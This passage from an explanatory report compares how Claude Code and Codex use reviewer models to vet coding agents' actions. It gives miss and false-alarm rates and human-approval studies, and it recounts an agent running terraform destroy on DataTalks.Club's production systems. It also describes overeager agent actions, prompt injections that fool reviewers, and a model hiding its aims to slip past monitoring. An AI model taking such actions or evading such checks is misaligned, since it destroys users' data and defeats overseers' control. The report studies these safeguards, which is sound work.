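The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. It represents about 9 misses, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to notice too.

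In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, and the reviewer treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that was worth the other errors it introduced.

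The reviewer handled the wording better than a command list, but it misjudged whether the user had asked for the action. The later rule that an approval must name the branch looks like a response to this problem, though Anthropic hasn't published a new miss rate for the same 52 actions.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later spent two weeks attacking the reviewer by inserting artificial harmful actions into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, including the repository facts, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. On those attacks, the improved reviewer caught about half of the ones it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points, so 7% isn't an estimate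 of the miss rate in everyday use.

### What the error rates mean for 10,000 calls

The second stage nearly triples the miss rate, but the tradeoff looks much better given how rare dangerous calls are. Suppose that an agent makes 10,000 calls and that 0.8% of them are dangerous, using the share of irreversible calls in Anthropic's study of its public API as a stand-in. That makes 80 dangerous calls and 9,920 harmless ones.

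| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls stopped | 75 | 66 |
| Dangerous calls missed | 5 | 14 |
| Harmless calls stopped | 843 | 40 |
| Share of stops that were warranted | 8% | 63% |

The second stage lets through eight or nine additional dangerous calls but avoids about 800 false alarms. Without it, eleven out of twelve stops would be false alarms.

The calculation combines a false alarm rate from Anthropic's employees, a miss rate from a small hand-picked set of overeager actions, and the 0.8% from outside developers' API calls. These rates may not all hold in one company's traffic. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its 10,000 calls included file reads and project edits, which never reach the reviewer. If they did, the false alarm rate among the calls the reviewer judges is higher than 0.4%.

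The 0.8% is probably also too high for this purpose, because it counts irreversible calls, many of which users want. If only 8 calls in 10,000 were both dangerous and unwanted, the two stages together would stop about 7 of them along with the same 40 harmless ones, so only about one stop in seven would be warranted. That is still tolerable when a stop makes the agent retry once, but it would be much less so if each stop interrupted a person.

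### Codex and the sandbox boundary

Codex instead first checks whether a command can run within the sandbox's limits on files and the network. When the agent needs to go beyond them, Auto-review sends its request for approval to a second Codex agent rather than the user. The sandbox boundary is therefore the first test of whether an action is consequential, and a model judges only the actions that would cross it.

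*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The ratios depend on how an organization sets up its sandbox.

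OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists other requests that go to the reviewer, such as a browser visit to a new website or a call to a Model Context Protocol tool whose hints require approval. Turning on Auto-review changes only who answers the request and doesn't enlarge the sandbox.

In OpenAI's own use of Codex, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions by itself, and high-risk actions if the user has sufficiently authorized them (OpenAI, 2026). A separate network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some sites, including the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar destinations.

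In published tests, this reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial overeager cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3% of artificial prompt injections that run outside code, steal secrets or upload files. That rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues write that the reviewer mostly let the additional attacks through because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

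Trębacz and colleagues estimated false alarms by testing the reviewer on real, user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% are false alarms only if the users were right to approve them, and Trębacz and colleagues built the reviewer partly because users sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand.

A reviewer with a 0.9% false-alarm rate would deny six or seven of 720 harmless requests, so all seven denials in the snapshot could be false alarms. Even if all seven were correct, a reviewer that catches about 90% of dangerous requests would have missed perhaps one more. That would make 8 dangerous requests in 10,000 actions, a tenth of the 0.8% in the example above. The comparison is loose, because the 90.3% catch rate comes from artificial cases and the figures don't show what happened inside the sandbox. Still, it suggests that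 unwanted dangerous actions are much rarer than irreversible ones.

### Where the two designs differ

| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Most calls other than reads and project edits | Requests to leave the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages, tool calls, project instructions, selected facts such as Git status | User's messages, tool calls, tool output, the agent's visible messages |
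| Can the reviewer look things up? | No, the host supplies the facts | Yes, with read-only checks, though it rarely does |
| After repeated denials | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |
| Published false alarm rate | 0.4% of real calls | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| Published miss rate | 17% of 52 real overeager actions | 9.7% of artificial overeager cases |

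Codex's lower miss rate and higher false alarm rate in the last two rows may reflect differences in the actions tested rather than in the reviewers. Codex's miss rate comes from artificial cases, which are often easier to recognize than real ones, and Claude Code's miss rate on artificial data leaks was 5.7%. Codex's false alarm rate covers only the actions that crossed the boundary, whereas Claude Code's covers a broader mix. The seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot are 0.07% of all 10,000 actions.

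The sandbox is a good test of external reach but a poor test of reversibility. With the network off, a command can't email a stranger, delete a cloud database or upload a secret, however the agent words it. But if a Python script would overwrite a day's unsaved work in the project folder, Codex would let it run without review because nothing crosses the boundary, while Claude Code would send the command to its reviewer. The boundary also catches many actions that don't matter, such as fetching a public web page, which is presumably why Codex's reviewer approves about 99% of what it receives.

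Claude Code has an optional sandbox that works alongside auto mode. For Codex, OpenAI advises users who see too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first, by adding a few writable folders or narrow rules, instead of instructing the reviewer to approve noisy requests.

Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, Codex's reads tool output. In the "cancel my job" case, it could see the list of jobs the agent chose from, or look up who owns the job, and so catch a wrong target that Claude Code's reviewer could only suspect. But tool output may contain an attacker's text. Codex withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning from the reviewer, so the reviewer also sees the agent's messages, which may contain justifications for its actions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a test of both designs on the same actions.

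Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against July 2026 versions of both systems. The test ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence about how well Claude Code's reviewer works, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with all permission checks off.

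The result is more informative about Codex. Without the sandbox and reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so the two together cut successful attacks by about two thirds. The test didn't separate their effects. It also used its own browser connection, without the protections built into either company's browser extension. Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older Claude model. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the comparison.

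### The limits that both companies state

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of human review for sensitive operations. In its March article, it acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reads every permission prompt carefully, and recommends it for people who would otherwise skip the prompts altogether. Anthropic has separately tested how carefully people read these prompts, using paid participants.

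Trębacz and colleagues report that both human and automated testers misled Codex's reviewer into approving commands. They are working on fixes but don't expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees. They also warn that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, which could make its request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox. Claude Code's reviewer is somewhat harder to mislead because it ignores the agent's explanations, but a harmful command that looks harmless would still get past it. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines Auto-review with the sandbox, monitoring and separate identities for agents.

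The 17% and 9.7% miss rates come from tests of older versions of the two reviewers. Claude Code's reviewer ran on Sonnet 4.6 in the March test. It now uses Sonnet 5 by default and has a much longer list of rules, and Anthropic has begun moving the review onto its own servers. Codex's reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking in the April test, and a new version came out in the summer.

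## An experiment comparing people with a reviewer model

How well a reviewer model can substitute for a person depends on how many dangerous commands the person would catch. Anthropic measured this in a study with 1,053 paid testers, published in August 2026 when the company announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. The testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while the reviewer model blocked 89% of the same commands.

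### One altered prompt per session

Anthropic recruited the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but nobody told them on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval did no damage.

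Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one side stopped. The other two cells follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer model blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer model allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A gap of 800 to 6 is far too large to be chance. Requiring the testers' approval as well as the model's would have made little difference, since 110 commands would have got through instead of 116. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the model blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the model wrongly allowed seem to have been harder for people to judge too.

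Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the model's refusal rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to make the swap. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were the fastest clickers from the start, part of the drop in refusals reflects that difference rather than fatigue.

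Fatigue can't explain most of the result, because even early in a session the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. It is still a plausible contributing cause, and Anthropic wrote in May that users pay less attention to each approval the more of them they see. Fatigue would be a reason to worry about the stricter labeling defaults that Yao and colleagues modeled, which would give users about two and a half times as many prompts.

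### What the test leaves open

The testers had little to lose because they were working in someone else's environment, and they may have assumed that a study wouldn't ask them to do anything harmful. A developer who approves the deletion of their own home directory may lose years of work. Developers working on their own projects would probably refuse more than 13.6%, though the study can't show how much more.

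It is also unclear how many testers could read a shell command. The article calls them "professional testers", but its chart, as reproduced by Willison (2026), labels them "paid developers". Anthropic gives no figures for their programming experience. If testers approved commands such as `rm -rf ~` because they didn't understand them, the low score would reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of attention.

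The published results cover only misses, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many ordinary prompts the testers refused, or how many the model would have blocked. The 0.4% false alarm rate comes from the March test, which used different actions and an older version of the reviewer.

Anthropic makes the reviewer and paid for the study, and the article doesn't list the commands. The reviewer's instructions name many kinds of dangerous action, so they probably already cover the commands that Anthropic considers clearly dangerous. The real overeager actions in the March test were less obvious because they looked like sensible attempts to finish the job, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the blast radius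 or the risk was not, and found a miss rate of 81%. Nobody has tested people on the same ambiguous cases, so the size of the model's lead on them is unknown. People could even do better than the model, since the user often knows which branches or jobs the request refers to.

The result also applies only to approving single commands as they come up. A person who approves a bad command may still notice the agent going wrong and interrupt it, or find the mistake when checking the finished work. Catching the mistake later is good enough for a bad file edit but too late for an irreversible deletion.

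Willison finds it easy to believe that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, especially those about prompt injection. One example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests. The program that fetches them also steals data. Neither the command nor the user's request would look wrong, and Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop such an attack.

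### Approvals and rejections in real use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. An approval rate this high doesn't prove that people click without reading, because if one prompt in a hundred concerned a dangerous action, a perfectly attentive person would approve the other 99%.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% with what happens when Claude presents a plan for approval before starting work. Users reject 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinize plans more closely. That is probably right, but plans may also deserve rejection more often. A plan contains many choices that the user might have made differently, and rejecting it can be a way to ask for another.

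Developers' reports fit the idea that they mainly check whether the agent is heading in the right direction. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approve at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading files with secrets, without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, but the difference was not significant.

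Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use doesn't fully explain it. The survey relies on what people remember and admit, and the sample isn't representative, but developers probably wouldn't exaggerate their own carelessness.

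### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for damage in real sessions from May and June 2026, starting from those its safety systems had flagged for review and using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The other measured severity, from a reversible change in the local workspace (0) through the deletion of rows in a production database (7) to irreversible harm across a company (10). The severity scale therefore combines reversibility, cost and reach.

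Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode's rate was lower at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 25 of them did severe harm, and the safety systems flagged all 25. If the systems flagged 400 manual sessions in total and 1,040 auto-mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no severe harm. Anthropic hasn't published the number of sessions flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out or calculate a margin of error for the percentages.

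The two groups of users also differed. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so its users had chosen it, and Anthropic was advising them to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anyone who followed that advice used manual mode for the most dangerous work, where a mistake was more likely to reach severity 7. On the other hand, auto mode lets an agent work longer without interruption, which gives each session more chances to go wrong and would make auto mode look worse than it is.

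The grading is also uncertain, because a model judged both the harm and whether the user had asked for it. The second judgment is the one Claude Code's reviewer most often got wrong in the March test. If the grader made the same kind of mistake, it would have wrongly counted some harmful actions as requested. Anthropic doesn't report how often the grades matched a person's. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode does no worse than manual approval in practice, but it is too weak to support the claim that auto mode more than halves serious harm.

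### People who expect trouble

Nobody has repeated the 1,053-tester study independently, but several researchers have measured how well people judge an agent's actions. The largest data set comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026) analyzed about 409,000 of these decisions in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players missed a third of the threats overall, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as `rm -rf /`.

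They therefore caught 88% of the blatant cases, almost the same rate as the reviewer model in Anthropic's study. The commands were different, and people who play such a game probably know more about shells than most people do. Still, the result suggests that many people can recognize clearly dangerous commands when they are looking for them, and that Anthropic's testers mostly weren't looking for them.

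Looking for threats led players to block safe commands too. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which clears old build output, 45% of the time. They also often missed threats in commands with familiar names. The one they missed most was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved, although the log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address.

The most careful independent experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's goals and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described every action in plain language. Participants who decided on all 18 refused about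 60% of the actions that went beyond the goals and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. They refused a public post about the trip most often (79%), and 65% refused the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet.

A second group received prompts only for the 10 actions that a model had flagged as doubtful, which included all 7 that went too far. Participants still approved 46% of those 7. They had fewer prompts than the first group and spent longer on each, roughly 12 seconds instead of 8, but did not refuse more. Some may have wanted the lounge pass, so not every approval was necessarily an error. But when a reviewer model refers doubtful actions to a person, that person can approve many of the actions the model was right to flag. Claude Code's auto mode has less of this problem because the agent usually finds a safer way after a block, though it sometimes asks the user for approval instead.

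*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. Volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt that briefly described the next action.

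| Who judged | Share of requests that were unsafe or unwanted | Refused, of those | Refused, of the harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Wauters's players | About 34% | About 66% | 45% for `rm -rf dist/` |
| Yan's participants, deciding on every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |

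For everyone except Anthropic's testers, at least a third of the requests were bad, which is nothing like ordinary work with an agent. Anthropic's design is closer to daily use in that respect, so its 13.6% is probably a better guide to what a busy person does, and the other figures to what an alert person can do. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. Consistent with this, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate for a post, without warning them that an attacker had compromised the agent helping them, and only 8.6% noticed the deception.

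The content of the prompt also matters. Some of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers used a prompt that repeated the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. They approved 24% of the unsafe requests instead of 55%. They also refused more of the harmless ones, 14% instead of 8%, and took a median of 33 seconds per decision instead of 16. Most of the improvement came from having the information at all. Volunteers who saw the same facts as a plain chronological log approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, and the study was too small to establish that the prompt stating the combined effect was better than the log. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

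## Previewing a change before it runs: Terraform plans and dry runs

Volunteers in a study by Hossain and colleagues approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt spelled out an action's combined effect. Some software can supply part of that information through a dry run, which previews a change before it runs. Terraform, HashiCorp's program for building cloud systems, shows a preview before every change unless the user tells it not to ask for approval. In February 2026, an agent used Terraform to delete the systems of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider.

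### How Terraform makes a plan

A Terraform user describes the servers, databases and networks they want in text files, called the configuration, and Terraform creates them through the cloud provider's API. Terraform also keeps a record, called the state, that links each item in the files to a real object, such as the name `postgres` to a particular Amazon database. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes had no such record and labeled the cloud objects instead, which failed because not every provider supports labels.

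According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, `terraform plan` first reads the current state of the objects Terraform already manages and updates its record of them. It then compares the configuration files with that record and lists the actions that would make the objects match the files.

| In the files | In the record | Planned action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Create |
| Yes, unchanged | Yes | None |
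| Yes, with a different setting | Yes | Change in place, or destroy and create again if the provider can't change that setting |
| No | Yes | Destroy |

Terraform looks up only the objects in its record, so a database that a colleague created by hand in the same account never appears in a plan. If the record is missing, Terraform treats every item in the files as new. This is why the first plan in HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan* lists everything for creation. By default, the record is a file on the user's computer. HashiCorp's *State* recommends keeping it in shared storage, partly because a local file can get lost.

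### Planning twice, or saving the plan

Terraform may make changes that were not in the plan a person approved. Suppose a reviewer approves a plan that changes one server, and a colleague then removes a test database from the configuration files. If an agent now runs `terraform apply`, Terraform makes a new plan that also deletes the database. It normally shows this plan and asks for approval, but the `-auto-approve` option skips that step, so Terraform deletes the database before anyone has reviewed that change.

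Saving the ten o'clock plan to a file avoids this. Terraform then performs only the actions in the file, and it rejects the file if its state record has changed since the plan was made. It doesn't ask for approval again, because it treats being given the file as approval, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. A host that relies on saved plans has to make sure the file a person reviewed is the file the agent applies, because the command `terraform apply tfplan` looks the same whatever the file contains, and an agent could write a new plan under the old name.

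A host can also check a saved plan with a program, since Terraform can export the plan as structured data that lists an action, such as `create` or `delete`, for each object. This data is a much better basis for a rule than the text of a shell command. In *Upgrading AWS RDS instance size, should I be using Terraform?*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a commenter recommends checking plans automatically and blocking any that contain a harmful action. The commenter adds that this needs an enforced automation environment, because otherwise someone can forget the check and apply a harmful plan. The exported plan can also contain passwords in readable form, so an agent that opens it may copy them into its own text.

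### A one-word edit that replaces a database

Suppose a company keeps its customer records in an Amazon database and asks an agent to encrypt the stored data. The agent changes `storage_encrypted = false` to `storage_encrypted = true` in the Terraform files. The file edit itself is trivial and easy to undo, and Claude Code's auto mode would allow it without consulting its reviewer.

Amazon, however, allows encryption only at the moment of creation, as AWS's *Encrypt an existing Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL DB instance* states. When a provider can't change a setting on an existing object, Terraform by default destroys the object and then creates a new one, according to HashiCorp's *The lifecycle Meta-Argument*. With most lines left out, the plan would look roughly like this:

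```
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "postgres" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The new database starts empty unless the files specify a saved copy for Amazon to restore. Having Terraform create the new database before destroying the old one shortens the outage but doesn't move the data.

A developer describes this case in another forum thread, *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*. Their settings told Amazon not to keep a final copy on deletion, so the replacement could have lost data. But they had also set `prevent_destroy`, which makes Terraform stop with an error when a plan would destroy the object, and had switched on Amazon's deletion protection. In *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, a user made a minor change unrelated to the database, and the new plan still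 replaced it. The only cause they could find in the plan was the same encryption setting changing from false to true.

One example in HashiCorp's tutorial ends with the same summary, one object to add and one to destroy, but the object is a randomly generated pet name, which can be replaced without loss. A host that only counted deletions would rate both plans the same. One that also looked at the type of object could stop the plan that touches an `aws_db_instance` and allow the one that replaces the pet name, though it still couldn't tell a test database from one holding customer records.

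### Dry runs in other tools

Other previews differ mainly in how much of the real operation they carry out. The simplest only list what the operation would affect. `git clean` deletes files that Git isn't tracking, so Git has no copy to restore. With the option `-n`, it prints the files' names and deletes nothing. By default, the command won't run unless the user asks for a preview, an interactive session or a forced run. This makes a person stop and think, but an agent can simply add `-f` to force the deletion.

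Kubernetes, the software that `kubectl` controls, goes further. In a server-side dry run, the server runs all its usual checks on the request and returns the object it would have stored, but doesn't store it. Operators can add their own checks, some of which contact other systems. Kubernetes (2019) told the people who write these checks to remove any side effects during a dry run and to declare that they had done so. If a request would trigger a check with side effects, the server fails the dry run. As with tool hints, the guarantee that a dry run has no side effects depends on each check's author declaring this correctly.

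According to the Kubernetes documentation, a dry run needs the same permission as the real request, so a company can't give an agent a Kubernetes credential that only previews changes. Terraform planning mostly involves reading data, so a company can let the agent plan with a read-only credential and withhold the credential that applies plans.

A database transaction is the most faithful of these previews, because the database runs the actual change. A transaction groups several operations so that the database either keeps them all (a commit) or discards them all (a rollback). An agent could start one, delete every customer who hasn't ordered since 2020, learn that this removed 12,000 rows, and roll back. Other users would still see the rows throughout. The preview is safe only if something other than the agent controls the last step, since committing instead of rolling back would make the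 deletion permanent.

A few changes also survive a rollback. According to PostgreSQL, the database doesn't undo changes to its sequences, the counters that generate identification numbers. That is usually harmless. Johnston (2022), in *Persistent changes in rolled-back transactions*, a reply on a PostgreSQL mailing list, adds two exceptions that are more serious: files written to disk and work done in a second database through a separate connection.

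### PowerShell's impact ratings

In Microsoft's PowerShell, adding `-WhatIf` to a deletion prints one line for each file it would remove. A command's developer also rates its impact as low, medium or high, and PowerShell asks for confirmation when the rating is at or above the threshold the user has set.

Microsoft's *ConfirmImpact Enum* describes the ratings as levels of "destructiveness" and suggests that marking a file read-only might be low and reformatting a disk high. In the post *ConfirmPreference*, Snover (2006) gives stopping a running program as an example of medium and removing a mailbox from a mail server as an example of high. The table applies the rule to three of these examples.

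| User's threshold | Mark a file read-only (low) | Stop a program (medium) | Remove a mailbox (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Medium | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| High (the default) | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| None | Runs | Runs | Runs |

This divides the work better than the tool hints do, because the person who knows the command rates it and the person who bears the risk decides when to be asked. But like a hint, the rating applies to the command regardless of its target, so stopping a calculator and stopping a company's mail server are both rated medium. A command whose author chooses no rating also counts as medium, and under the default threshold it runs without asking for confirmation. The Model Context Protocol does the opposite and treats an unlabeled tool as destructive by default.

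A worse defect in the preview is that PowerShell doesn't pass `-WhatIf` along when a function in one script module calls a function in another, as Marquette explains in *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*, an article that Microsoft republished. A user who previews a command that combines two modules may therefore cause a real change, even if each module handles previews correctly by itself. Marquette calls this very dangerous and advises module authors to pass the setting on explicitly. An agent host that classed every command containing `-WhatIf` as harmless would make the same mistake as one that classed the Prisma command that wiped a database as harmless because it contained the word "diff".

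### What a preview leaves out

A preview covers only the objects its tool manages. Terraform manages a virtual machine as a whole, so HashiCorp's *Forcing Re-creation of Resources* warns that Terraform typically can't detect that the software inside has crashed. For the same reason, a plan that deletes a database doesn't mention the booking website that depends on it, unless the same files also define the website.

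Some values don't exist until the change runs. Terraform marks these "(known after apply)" and has to plan as if they might differ. In *Unnecessary destruction when attributes depend on another resource that is destroyed*, tmccombs describes renewing a website's security certificate and finding that Terraform also replaced the related address records, although their contents hadn't changed. A reader who sees many unnecessary replacements in plans may start to skip over replacements, including ones that matter.

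Objects can also change between the preview and the run. A saved plan fixes the list of actions but not the contents of the objects, so a database that was empty at the preview may hold a day's orders by the time the plan runs. Terraform users with large systems often turn off the step that reads the real objects, because querying each one is slow. Terraform then plans from its stored record, and HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect.

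Messages are the effect most easily left out of a preview. A Terraform plan might list a new subscription to an Amazon alert service, including an email address. Creating the subscription makes Amazon email that address to ask for confirmation, but the plan doesn't show that this email will be sent.

Some operations can't be fully rehearsed. PostgreSQL can't drop a database inside a transaction, so the rollback method works for deleting rows but not for dropping the whole database. An email draft shows the text but not how the recipient will react, and a rehearsal of a bank transfer can't move the money and then bring it back.

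### The loss of DataTalks.Club's infrastructure

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* recounts that the agent advised giving the site its own Terraform setup. Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month and added the site to the setup that already ran the course platform.

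He had recently changed laptops, and Terraform's record of the existing resources was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to create everything again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the plan listed about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. He saw at once that this was wrong, but the agent was running in a mode that skips approval prompts and had already started to apply the plan. He stopped it after it had created some duplicates.

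He then asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the Terraform folder, including the old record, from the other laptop. The agent unpacked this archive and replaced the current record with the old one, which he didn't notice. When deleting the duplicates one by one became awkward, the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the record. It said that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. That sounded right to him, so he let it run.

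| Moment | What Terraform's record listed | What `terraform destroy` would have deleted |
|---|---|---|
| New laptop, before the first run | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the interrupted run | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | The course platform | The course platform |

The command was the same in the second and third rows, but the agent's argument for it was sound in the second and disastrous in the third. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop that confused the automation about what was real. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion happened because Terraform by then had an accurate record of the real systems.

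The database, network, servers and load balancers were gone, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The automated snapshots Grigorev had counted on disappeared with the database. To reach Amazon's support staff quickly, he had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. They found a copy that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

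A destroy plan based on the old record would have listed the production database by name and identifier, along with everything around it. Terraform normally shows this list before `terraform destroy` deletes anything, and proceeds only if the user types "yes". But Grigorev's timeline refers to an auto-approve command, so the step that would have displayed the list was probably switched off.

It is less certain that he would have understood the list. He had caught the first bad plan because it was much longer than the handful of new resources he expected. This time he expected a list of duplicates, and many entries would have had the same names as the originals because Terraform had made both from the same files. They would have differed in details such as identifiers and creation dates, which a careful reader would have noticed but someone tired at eleven at night might have missed. Even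 a careful reader would probably not have learned about the snapshots, since Amazon deleted them as part of deleting the database.

Grigorev blames himself rather than the agent, and has stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He reviews every plan and runs destructive steps himself. He moved the record to shared storage, turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He still uses one AWS account for everything because a separate production account seemed like too much overhead for one person.

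### Staged and simulated changes for agents

If a tool has no preview, the host can create one by having the agent do its work in an isolated environment. For files, the operating system can put a layer over the disk that collects every write and deletion and leaves the original files unchanged. The host then shows the collected changes, and the user keeps or discards them. Such a layer over the developer's live files would have provided the preview that was missing in the Windows junction case. The layer holds back only file changes, so the host also has to cut off the network to prevent a script from, for example, sending an email.

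Programmers already stage code this way, by working on a branch and opening a pull request. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the accepted ones were merged without further changes. Reviewers therefore altered nearly half of what they accepted, which is much closer to how Claude Code's users treat plans, 39% of which they reject, than to how they treat permission prompts. However, reviewers were mostly judging whether the code was good, and the figures don't show how many dangerous changes they caught.

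When nobody can stage an action, such as a click on someone else's website, a language model can try to predict the result. The idea goes back at least to ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues built in 2023 to test agents before release. One model simulated the tools' output, so an agent could "transfer" money or "delete" files that didn't exist, and another model graded the damage. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would have been real ones. The safest agent failed in 23.9% of the test cases, though the researchers had designed those cases to be risky and the models date from 2023.

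In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a web agent that simulates its options before each step. A model describes in words what each possible click would lead to, and the system scores the descriptions and takes the best click. One reason they give for simulating is that actions on real websites, such as purchases, often can't be undone. Agents that simulated before acting completed more tasks than agents that simply acted. They did about as well as agents that tried several paths and backtracked, while working four to five times as efficiently. The benchmark measured completed tasks, not avoided accidents, so the results are only indirect evidence that a simulation would stop a harmful click.

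A simulated preview is also limited by the facts the model has. If a model that had read only the conversation were asked what `terraform destroy` would do on Grigorev's laptop, it would probably have predicted the removal of some duplicates, as Grigorev expected. Terraform's own plan would have been correct because Terraform reads the state file to produce it.

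## Two scales that grade actions by whether they can be undone

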